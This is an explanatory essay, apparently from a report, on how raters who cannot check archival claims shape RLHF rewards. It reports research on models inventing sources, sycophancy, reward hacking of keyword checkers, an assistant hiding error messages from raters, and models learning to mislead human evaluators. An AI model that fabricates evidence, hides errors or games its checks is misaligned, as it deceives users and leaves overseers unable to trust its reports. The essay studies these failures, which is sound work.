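The method gives a reliable total without settling individual cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 464 possible invented references in computing education but could confirm only 30 by hand. It was deliberately cautious, so more of the candidates may have been invented. The company GPTZero had the same problem with papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company's software flagged citations it couldn't find, and people then had to rule out real archival sources and works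 the databases hadn't listed yet. This left 100 probable inventions in 53 papers.

The measured rate of fabricated references also depends on which references are checked. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in The Lancet that verified 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues put the excess in PubMed Central at 0.27% in August 2025, or one in 370. The figures differ partly because the Lancet figure averages several years. The Lancet study also verified only references with a standard identifier, which left out more than 28 million others, and an invented reference may well be less likely to have a working identifier.

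Even easy checks may not get done. Among 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, 85.3% of the references suspected of being invented remained after a journal published the paper. An editor could have found most of them by searching for the titles. But a title search confirms only that a work exists, and Wiki Education's review showed that real sources often don't contain the claims they are cited for.

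No comparable index covers unpublished records, because archives' catalogues usually don't list individual documents. The audit of 111 million references is also little help, because it excluded references that didn't look academic, which probably included most citations of letters and government files. An archive that has kept count of failed document requests could use the number from before 2022 as a baseline for the number now.

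### When the checker finds nothing

An automated checker needs a rule for claims it finds no evidence about. SAFE sorted relevant facts into "supported" and "not supported", so a fact missing from the search results got the same label as one the results contradicted. The VEX-Bench agent had a separate verdict for insufficient evidence, which is better, but users still have to decide how to treat claims that receive it.

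How much a failed search means depends on how likely the checker would be to find a real document. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a source exists, and that the checker never finds a match for an invented one. If the source is a published paper, the index in the audit would miss it at most about 1.5% of the time, so a failed search lowers the chance that the paper exists from 50% to at most about 1.5%. If the source is a textual record at NARA, where 3.78% of the pages are online, a failed search lowers the chance only to 49%.

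The second figure applies if the record is as likely to be online as any other. A failed search would be stronger evidence if the record were an ancestor's will, which is more likely to be online, and even weaker evidence if it were a ministry's internal memo, which is less likely to be.

Huang and colleagues found the same limit in their results. The articles that looked hardest to check had the largest share of claims with insufficient evidence, and they note that their agent could search only public information. Some of the invented articles named real government agencies and made claims that the agent couldn't settle without an expert or private data. An invented archival claim likewise names a real archive and depends on a file that the agent can't reach.

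A checker that finds no evidence for a claim can go wrong by marking it false or by leaving it out. Suppose a checker gets 100 claims about unpublished records, 50 of them true and 50 describing invented documents, and can find 4% of the real records online. It confirms two claims and finds nothing for the other 98. If it marks those 98 as false, it rejects 48 true claims. If it leaves them out, it reports perfect accuracy based on two claims and ignores 50 inventions. The only accurate verdict on the 98 is that nobody has checked them, which is close to DeepSeek's answer about Setsuko's diary.

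### Does checking become the scarce input?

The economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors expect this imbalance to spread through the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it becomes the main limit on how much of that work has any value. Their model compares two costs for each task:

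cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × *A*)

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *H* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power and *A* is the available knowledge, public and private. In the second formula, *t* is the time until the truth about the result is known, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is the checker's pay. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. Hiring a checker with twice the experience halves the cost of verifying only if pay stays the same. If that checker earns three times as much, the cost rises by 50%.

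In the model, handing a task to AI is safe when automation costs less than human labor and someone is willing to pay the full cost of checking the result. Archival claims often fail the second condition, as in the example of the 200 readers with 50p each. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI for such tasks anyway, because the companies keep the savings and other people bear much of the harm from undetected mistakes.

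The strongest objection is that the formula for the cost to verify omits computing power, which has made some kinds of verification much cheaper. The widening gap follows largely from that omission. An agent that checks an article for 18 cents and a program that looks up 111 million references both appear to be counterexamples.

The paper's definitions offer a way around this by counting a check as ordinary production, rather than verification, if a machine can carry it out against a fixed measure, as when a program passes a test. This protects the theory but makes the claim that verification stays scarce partly true by definition, since checks that machines can do this way no longer count. A more substantial reply is that AI checkers may be unreliable. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini warns that an AI checker may share the assumptions of the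 AI it is checking and give companies a false sense of confidence.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, takes up the same objection for scientific papers. He argues that better models won't solve the problem because careless authors can keep using worse ones and each paper needs its own check. Neither point is decisive, since a good checker can also catch the output of bad models, and a program can check many papers at once. His argument about how papers are written is more persuasive. Everyone who checks an ordinary paper has to work out again which evidence supports which claim. If the author recorded those links, every later check would take less work, whether a person or a machine did it.

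The objection to Catalini's argument is a good one for claims whose evidence is online, and the cost of checking them may well keep falling. It is much weaker for undigitized records, because an AI can't read a page that nobody has photographed, however much computing power it has. But Catalini's model doesn't describe this case very well either. It divides the whole delay by the checker's experience, but an expert who orders a file from The National Archives may wait just as long for the copies as a beginner, so access to the records is scarce as well as human judgment.

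Part of the cost therefore depends on investment. *Redrawing the AI Map* suggests that where work is hard to verify only because nobody has paid for the tools, it should become easier to verify as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund ground truth as a public good. A scanned and indexed record would qualify, because paying for it once serves everyone who later needs to check it.

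## How does an unchecked claim change what a model is rewarded for?

A rater who lacks the time or money to check a claim still has to choose between two answers, and RLHF trains the model on that choice as it does on any other. A simple calculation shows how much this can raise the reward for an invented archival claim. None of the experiments below trained a model on archival claims, but they provide evidence from comparable settings: arithmetic, general knowledge, software installation and medical questions.

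### From a choice to a reward

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward *r*, and turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

The logistic function converts the difference in reward between two responses, A and B, into the probability that a rater chooses A. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training finds the rewards that best explain raters' choices. If raters choose A with probability P, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(P / (1 − P)).

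Suppose a user asks what the clerk wrote in the 1931 memo. Answer A gives a quotation and a box number, both invented. Answer B says that the record cannot be confirmed. The rater checks with probability *c* and, after checking, always prefers B. Without checking, the rater prefers A with probability *q*. The invention therefore wins with probability

P = (1 − *c*) × *q*

If raters check 5% of the time and otherwise prefer the invented claim 80% of the time, the invented claim wins 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of comparisons. This gives it a reward advantage of ln(0.76 / 0.24), or about 1.15, even though every rater who checked chose correctly.

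The 80% is only an illustration, and experiments on raters give a better idea of the real figure, but the direction of the effect is plausible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels as remedies.

The preference reverses only when *c* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*q*). For *q* = 0.8, the threshold is 37.5%. If raters were less impressed by the invention and *q* were 0.6, checking 17% would be enough. Checking 37.5% of 10,000 comparisons means 3,750 checks, which would cost about £240,000 at £64.07 each, the price of seeing one easily found file at The National Archives. Checking 5% would cost about £32,000.

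### From a reward to behavior

When developers adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards, they also subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new probabilities of answers differ from the old ones. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the ideal solution:

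new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(*r*/β)

For two answers, this multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). With a gap of 1.15 and β = 0.5, the odds rise about tenfold. A model that originally invented one answer for every four admissions (20% of the time) would now invent about 2.5 for every admission (71% of the time). The table repeats the calculation for other rates of checking.

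| Comparisons checked | Raters prefer the invention | Reward gap | Inventions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 5% | 76% | 1.15 | 71% |
| 20% | 64% | 0.58 | 44% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 10% |
| 75% | 20% | −1.39 | 2% |

Training would still more than double the share of inventions if a fifth of the comparisons were checked. Checking 37.5% of them would keep the share at its starting level.

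The result is very sensitive to β and also depends on how often the model invented answers originally. With β = 1, a 5% checking rate would lead the model to invent 44% of its answers, and with β = 0.1 it would almost never report that it couldn't confirm the record. If the model originally invented only one answer in 1,000, the same tenfold rise in the odds would bring that rate to about 1%.

Some developers skip the separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the same equations so that a model can learn directly from raters' comparisons. If raters preferred an invented claim, the model learns that preference.

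Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about models that agree with a user's false belief. Training makes such agreement more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the answers with high rewards. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger training.)

They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the model wrote more candidates, the share of kept answers that agreed with the user rose on the questions where agreement had scored better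 and fell on the others.

This is good evidence that a reward gap can shift behavior in the predicted direction. The correct answers to these questions were available, and the reward models still often scored the wrong ones higher. A reward model has even less information for judging an archival claim.

Under the same theory, catching only the clumsiest inventions may not be enough. Suppose the model produces five kinds of invention equally often. Four of them beat the admission 76% of the time, and the fifth is so implausible that it loses 99% of the time. The average reward gap between inventions and the admission is almost zero. But at β = 0.5, inventions would still rise from 20% of answers to 67%, because training would remove the implausible kind and make the other four more common.

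### How realistic is the example?

The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly, and training that reaches the ideal solution, none of which is exactly true in practice. Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions and acknowledge that departures from them could alter the predicted effect. The predicted direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the tenfold figure.

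The formula also assumes, too generously, that a rater who checks is always right. A rater who only confirmed that the sources existed would have accepted Irving's claims. Such a quick check would count towards *c* in a company's records without having the assumed effect.

Raters might also have a third answer to choose from, one that describes the memo as unconfirmed but names the series most likely to hold it and explains how to order a search. They might well prefer this answer to the invented one. If so, the example exaggerates the danger.

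The most important assumption is that the reward model can distinguish invented claims from genuine ones. If an invented quotation looks just like a real one, the reward model will give both about the same reward. Suppose half of the specific claims that raters see are genuine, and that raters who confirm one prefer it to the admission. With 5% checked, specific claims as a group win 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 78.5% of comparisons. Even if raters checked every claim, the group would win half of its comparisons, so the average reward still wouldn't favor the admission. Developers can penalize wrong answers more heavily only when somebody has found them to be wrong.

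### Why don't more raters solve the problem?

Whether extra raters help depends on the kind of mistake they make. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on other features, as when a checker accepts any answer containing a certain keyword. Preferring an unchecked claim because it comes with a quotation and a box number is a systematic error.

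If raters checked every claim but pressed the wrong button 20% of the time, they would choose the admission in 80% of comparisons, and the reward gap would be 1.39 in its favor. More comparisons would make developers more confident of the correct preference.

When raters don't check the invention, collecting more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of their mistaken preference. The standard error of the estimated 76% preference would be about 4.3 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 0.4 with 10,000. Majority voting would make the problem worse, because if three raters judged each pair independently, the majority would choose the invention 85% of the time.

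*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same statistical point about stress. If stress pushes many raters' judgments in the same direction, averaging their ratings may not remove the shift, even when the raters work independently. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so it doesn't show that stressed raters behave this way, but the argument applies to any bias that raters share.

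Egashira and colleagues tested the effects of random and systematic errors by training small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An automatic checker supplied the reward, and the researchers deliberately added mistakes to it. Moderate random error slowed training but had little effect on the final result. When the checker systematically rejected some correct answers, this also mainly slowed training, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format.

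False positives, wrong answers that a checker accepts as right, did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", a model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word, but its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model had learned to write what looked like a computer program, followed by an arbitrary number where the program's output would go.

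That looks a lot like an invented quotation, because both present the result of work that nobody did and earn a reward when the checker doesn't look for the work. The comparison is limited because the researchers chose the keyword and made the checker accept it every time. When a keyword earned the false reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Partial checking can therefore help, provided that an honest answer earns more on average.

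The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of later results, because a mistake that was rare at first could still ruin training once the model learned to trigger it. A company that tested its raters on an early model's answers, few of which cited archives, might therefore miss the problem.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and reach a similar conclusion, that the type of error matters more than its frequency. For random errors, they describe a useful measure of how much a checker's verdicts depend on the truth:

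J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has a J of 0. Suppose raters check 5% of claims and always judge those correctly. For the rest, they choose a specific claim over the admission 80% of the time, whether or not it is genuine. Overall, they accept 76% of inventions and reject 19% of genuine claims, so J = 1 − 0.76 − 0.19 = 0.05, which equals the share of claims they check. The other 95% of comparisons teach the model that raters prefer specific claims, but nothing about which claims are true.

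Random error isn't always harmless either. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

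### When the rater sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of RLHF for raters who can't see everything a model did. They assume that the model has access to the full state of its environment, while the rater sees only some observations, such as a log file. From these the rater forms a belief, which is a probability for each sequence of events that could have happened. The rater uses this belief to compare the expected value of two outcomes, then chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The training method wrongly treats the rater as having seen everything.

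If the same events always produce the same observations, and there are unlimited comparisons, RLHF favors the behavior that looks best to the rater. This may differ from the behavior that is best. Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF selects a worse behavior for this reason, compared with a truly best one that it passes over, at least one of two failures must occur:

- In **deceptive inflation**, the rater overestimates the model's results by more than they would with the best behavior, and the model's results also look better.
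- In **overjustification**, the rater underestimates the model's results by less, but the model achieves this at a real cost, so the outcome is worse.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software. In one, the assistant can hide error messages. If a program is missing from the log, either the assistant didn't try to install it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. When raters rarely suspect a hidden error, training rewards hiding errors. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can produce a long report that the rater would rather not read. If raters tend to take no message as a sign that the assistant skipped the installation, training rewards the long report.

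An invented diary entry fits the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require intent. In overjustification, the model might answer honestly but list every catalogue it searched, because raters assume that a short admission of ignorance means it didn't try.

The theory fits archival claims imperfectly, because a chatbot asked about an undigitized diary usually hasn't seen it and so doesn't know the full state any more than the rater does. It fits better when applied to what the chatbot did before answering. The chatbot's logs can show whether it opened a source or wrote a quotation without one, and a rater who reads only the answer can't see this.

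The theorem also doesn't predict how often the failures occur. Lang and colleagues tested it with simulated raters on the installation tasks, where the model had only a few actions to choose from. The results mostly matched the predicted switching points, which supports the mathematics but doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, because their estimates would then be right on average even if they checked nothing. A rater who knew that a chatbot invents nine out of ten quotations from unpublished diaries would give such quotations little credit. But raters rarely know this rate, and it would change during training.

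### Can the true reward be recovered?

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. If they knew each rater's beliefs, they could look for the values that would explain the rater's choices, without assuming that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect behavior. In other cases, different values lead to exactly the same choices, and developers can't tell them apart by collecting more feedback of the same kind.

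Suppose two raters each believe that a typical quotation has an 80% chance of being genuine. The first values a genuine quotation at 1 and an invented one at −1, so the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The second values a genuine quotation at 0.75 and an invented one at 0, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. The two would make the same choices, although only the first objects to inventions.

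Having the raters also judge some quotations they knew to be invented would resolve the ambiguity. The first rater would score these at −1 and the second at 0, so developers could work out how much each rater values genuine quotations. In general, developers can tell different values apart only if raters' beliefs vary enough across the examples.

Taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best action in three of four small tests where the usual method chose a worse one. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous according to the theory, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the recovered values.

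Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic, however. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead use beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether a proof is correct. They suggest adapting a large AI model to represent those beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

Even if it worked, it would recover only what raters care about. Developers could learn that raters want genuine quotations and strongly dislike invented ones, but still not know whether the clerk wrote the words in answer A. To find out, someone has to find the memo, or at least establish that the model never had a source for it.

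### Where does feedback come from in 2026?

Besides human comparisons, developers now get feedback from automatic checks, which compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests, and from models that grade answers. A grading model often works from a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models trained on preferences can score almost anything but are hard to inspect, while automatic checks are reliable but work only when a program can verify the outcome.

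According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases to reward its model on tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced the conventional reward model with rubrics, and the model that writes the answers also grades them. The model is trained in both roles with only a small amount of human annotation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also describe rubric-like criteria, but that developers often document these practices only in part.

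Both paid raters and ordinary users have the problem described above. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users could give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model had read.

Automatic checks avoid the problem when they have a correct answer to compare with, but an undigitized record usually has none unless somebody has already read it. A program could check something easier, such as whether a reference number appears in the catalogue, but the four numbers Gemini gave for Francis Beaton's will would have passed because they all belonged to real wills. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure in logic puzzles, where a checker tested only the final labels. Models learned to list the labels without finding the rule behind them, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

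Rubrics make the criteria explicit, but someone still has to judge whether an answer meets them. Suppose a rubric gives four points for identifying a specific document, four for explaining what it says and two for acknowledging uncertainty, and subtracts eight for inventing a source. The usual formula divides the total by the ten available points. An invented source scores 0.8 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, while an answer that only admits uncertainty scores 0.2. The grader would have to catch more than three-quarters of invented sources for admitting uncertainty to score higher on average.

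A grading model that can't open the record is unlikely to do that, and such models tend to be too lenient anyway. In a study of rubrics for science questions that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak grader was compared with a panel of stronger models. By the panel's standard, it accepted 19.8% of unmet criteria and rejected 4.4% of met ones. Graders also share many of their mistakes. In another study, the votes of nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

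Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) provide the best counterevidence in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different models to grade the answers against rubrics. Models trained with one inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one percentage point below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. Its estimated grading cost was 98.8% lower than that of the leading models that scored the final results. Agreement with those leading models didn't reliably predict which grader would train the best model.

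Imperfect grading is therefore often, but not always, good enough. Very weak graders could leave a model worse than it was before training, and so did self-grading in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. That result is a reason for caution about self-grading, but it isn't a fair test of DeepSeek's method, which also trains the model to grade.

The study's encouraging result is hard to extend to archival claims. Plesner and colleagues used three leading models to measure success, and they caution that agreement with such a model doesn't establish the truth. Two human experts reviewed 50 of one model's verdicts on the medical rubrics and found no errors. That is some reassurance for questions an expert can judge by reading the answer, but no grader or expert can judge a quotation from an undigitized memo that way.

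## How well do raters judge what they cannot check?

The example of the 1931 memo assumed that a rater who doesn't check will prefer an invented quotation to an admission of ignorance 80% of the time. In the experiments below, people judged answers about stories, computer programs, web searches and single facts. These settings are comparable, but none of the experiments measured that preference for archival claims. The results still give some idea of how often people accept wrong answers and what persuades them.

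### Three minutes with a long story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

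In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could write their own tests and run the program on them.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other learned from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest available tests, because raters in a pilot had usually written only two or three simple tests themselves.

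| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of percentages covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The model's accuracy barely improved. After training with the first reward model, raters did worse than chance. If people chose inventions over admissions as often as these raters accepted wrong answers, inventions would go from losing most comparisons before that training to winning most of them afterward.

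The raters put as much effort into judging the trained models as the untrained ones. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the untrained model's (540 seconds). Their comments suggest that the answers had become more convincing. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the untrained version sometimes made up nonsense, or argued for one option and ended up defending the other. The trained version invented plausible statistics and kept its argument consistent. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the rater wrote.

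Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the study and found serious problems in its code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question-answering model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward model saw the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and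 the reward model couldn't identify correct answers. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena preferences using a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they asked to reason before answering. They also gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they removed most of the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but probably not the whole original result.

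Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two versions. The original team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't see everything either, but the published paper doesn't mention this. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how large it is in ordinary RLHF, and they are probably right.

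The results for the human raters are more reliable because they don't depend on what produced the trained model's arguments. People who had the story in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers.

The flaw also makes the experiment more relevant to archival claims than its designers intended, though this is an inference from the setup. When a chatbot answers a question about an undigitized diary, neither the chatbot nor the reward model has the text. Chandna and colleagues fixed the problem by supplying the full text of the story, which nobody can do with a record that exists only on paper. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

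### Confident wording and admissions of ignorance

An earlier study showed that tone affects whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or assertively, and hid the instruction from the raters. Crowdworkers marked each text for seven kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates.

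| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts contained the most factual errors, and crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every reported error was real, crowdworkers caught only about one in eleven errors in the assertive texts, compared with just over half in the cautious ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer factual statements, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers found a much larger share of them.

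These estimates are rough. The sample included about 60 texts per instruction, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on 15 errors or fewer. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and the models are from 2023. But the crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have caught many of these errors.

The same study offers the closest evidence on how raters judge admissions of ignorance. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less. This supports the assumption that raters often prefer an invented answer to none. But refusing to write a product description is a failure, while saying that a memo can't be confirmed may be the best available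 answer. Raters might treat the two differently, especially if their instructions explained the difference.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants were most confident in answers that sounded certain, less confident in those that sounded somewhat sure, and least confident in those that began with "I am not sure." A chatbot that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong would therefore help readers judge its answers. But longer explanations also made participants more confident, though no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

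### Length and citations

Citations point raters to evidence, but many people seem to give credit for a citation without opening it. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzes more than 12,000 votes by people who compared answers from chatbots with web access. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. The researchers then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which a positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

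These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by varying the citations in an experiment. Participants saw a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have caused this, since people who already doubted an answer could have been more likely to check.

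Researchers did better on questions in their own fields. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 published researchers compared answers that cited scientific papers, casting about 20,800 votes after an hour's training. Supporting citations were again associated with winning (0.155), but irrelevant or contradicting ones were associated with losing (−0.154). The number of citations made little difference.

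*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that the researchers judging them preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. Both effects were small. An answer whose range of sources was one standard deviation wider than average was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win. When four language models judged the same pairs, the figure was between 5.2 and 7.5 points, although the models couldn't open the sources.

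The SciArena results don't establish that experts are immune to decorative citations, because the researchers differed from the Search Arena users in several ways. They had training, and they judged answers in a plain format. The citations were to papers that a search system had already found, and the researchers could open them. An expert's knowledge of a field may help with a letter that nobody has digitized, but the expert can't open the letter in the same way.

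### Which kinds of AI help made raters better?

An AI assistant could do some of the searching for raters who lack time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the truth. The raters, recruited through the website Prolific, could search the web.

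Working without help, individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote among several raters got 80.6% right. An AI checker with a search engine got 87.7%. The checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

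Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI checker's output. The results for the 280 difficult sentences show why seeing more of the output wasn't always better.

| What the raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
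| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures, given that the AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences.)

Seeing the AI's verdicts and reasoning helped raters a lot when the AI was right and hurt them a lot when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call the second effect over-reliance. Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw the AI's overall verdict and confidence without its reasoning. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone and a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts both made little difference.

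Of the nine kinds of help tested, only quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and that result could be due to chance. If all nine were useless and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one result that strong. A later experiment reached 91.3% accuracy by combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of raters who saw quotations, but it admitted people who had taken part before, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

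Practice also helped in the final round, where raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved raters' results on the difficult sentences, and the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made those results worse. In a separate test, the researchers offered raters double pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the verdicts still followed the AI when it was wrong.

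The AI can't quote an undigitized memo, so raters lose the useful part of this assistance and get only reasoning and a verdict, which were the parts that misled them. Dividing the work between people and AI would also help less. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the benefit of combining the two depends on whether they make different mistakes and whether there is a way to exploit the difference. If neither has seen the memo, both may accept the same plausible but false claim about it.

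### Do experts and extra time help?

Historians can contribute to training by writing an answer key in advance instead of judging each answer. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a test based on the Chinese imperial examination, six historians each wrote 100 questions with model answers and marking criteria, drawing on 125 works. Two senior historians then checked all the questions. An answer key like this can't cover a question that a user later asks about a letter no historian has read.

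When people judge historical answers directly, they often disagree. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people independently judged 30 answers for historical revisionism. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A panel of language models scored 0.72 for agreement with the human majority, which the researchers took as a sign that the models could stand in for people. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because a majority is usually less erratic than the individuals in it. The models' score also measures agreement with people, who may all be missing the same document.

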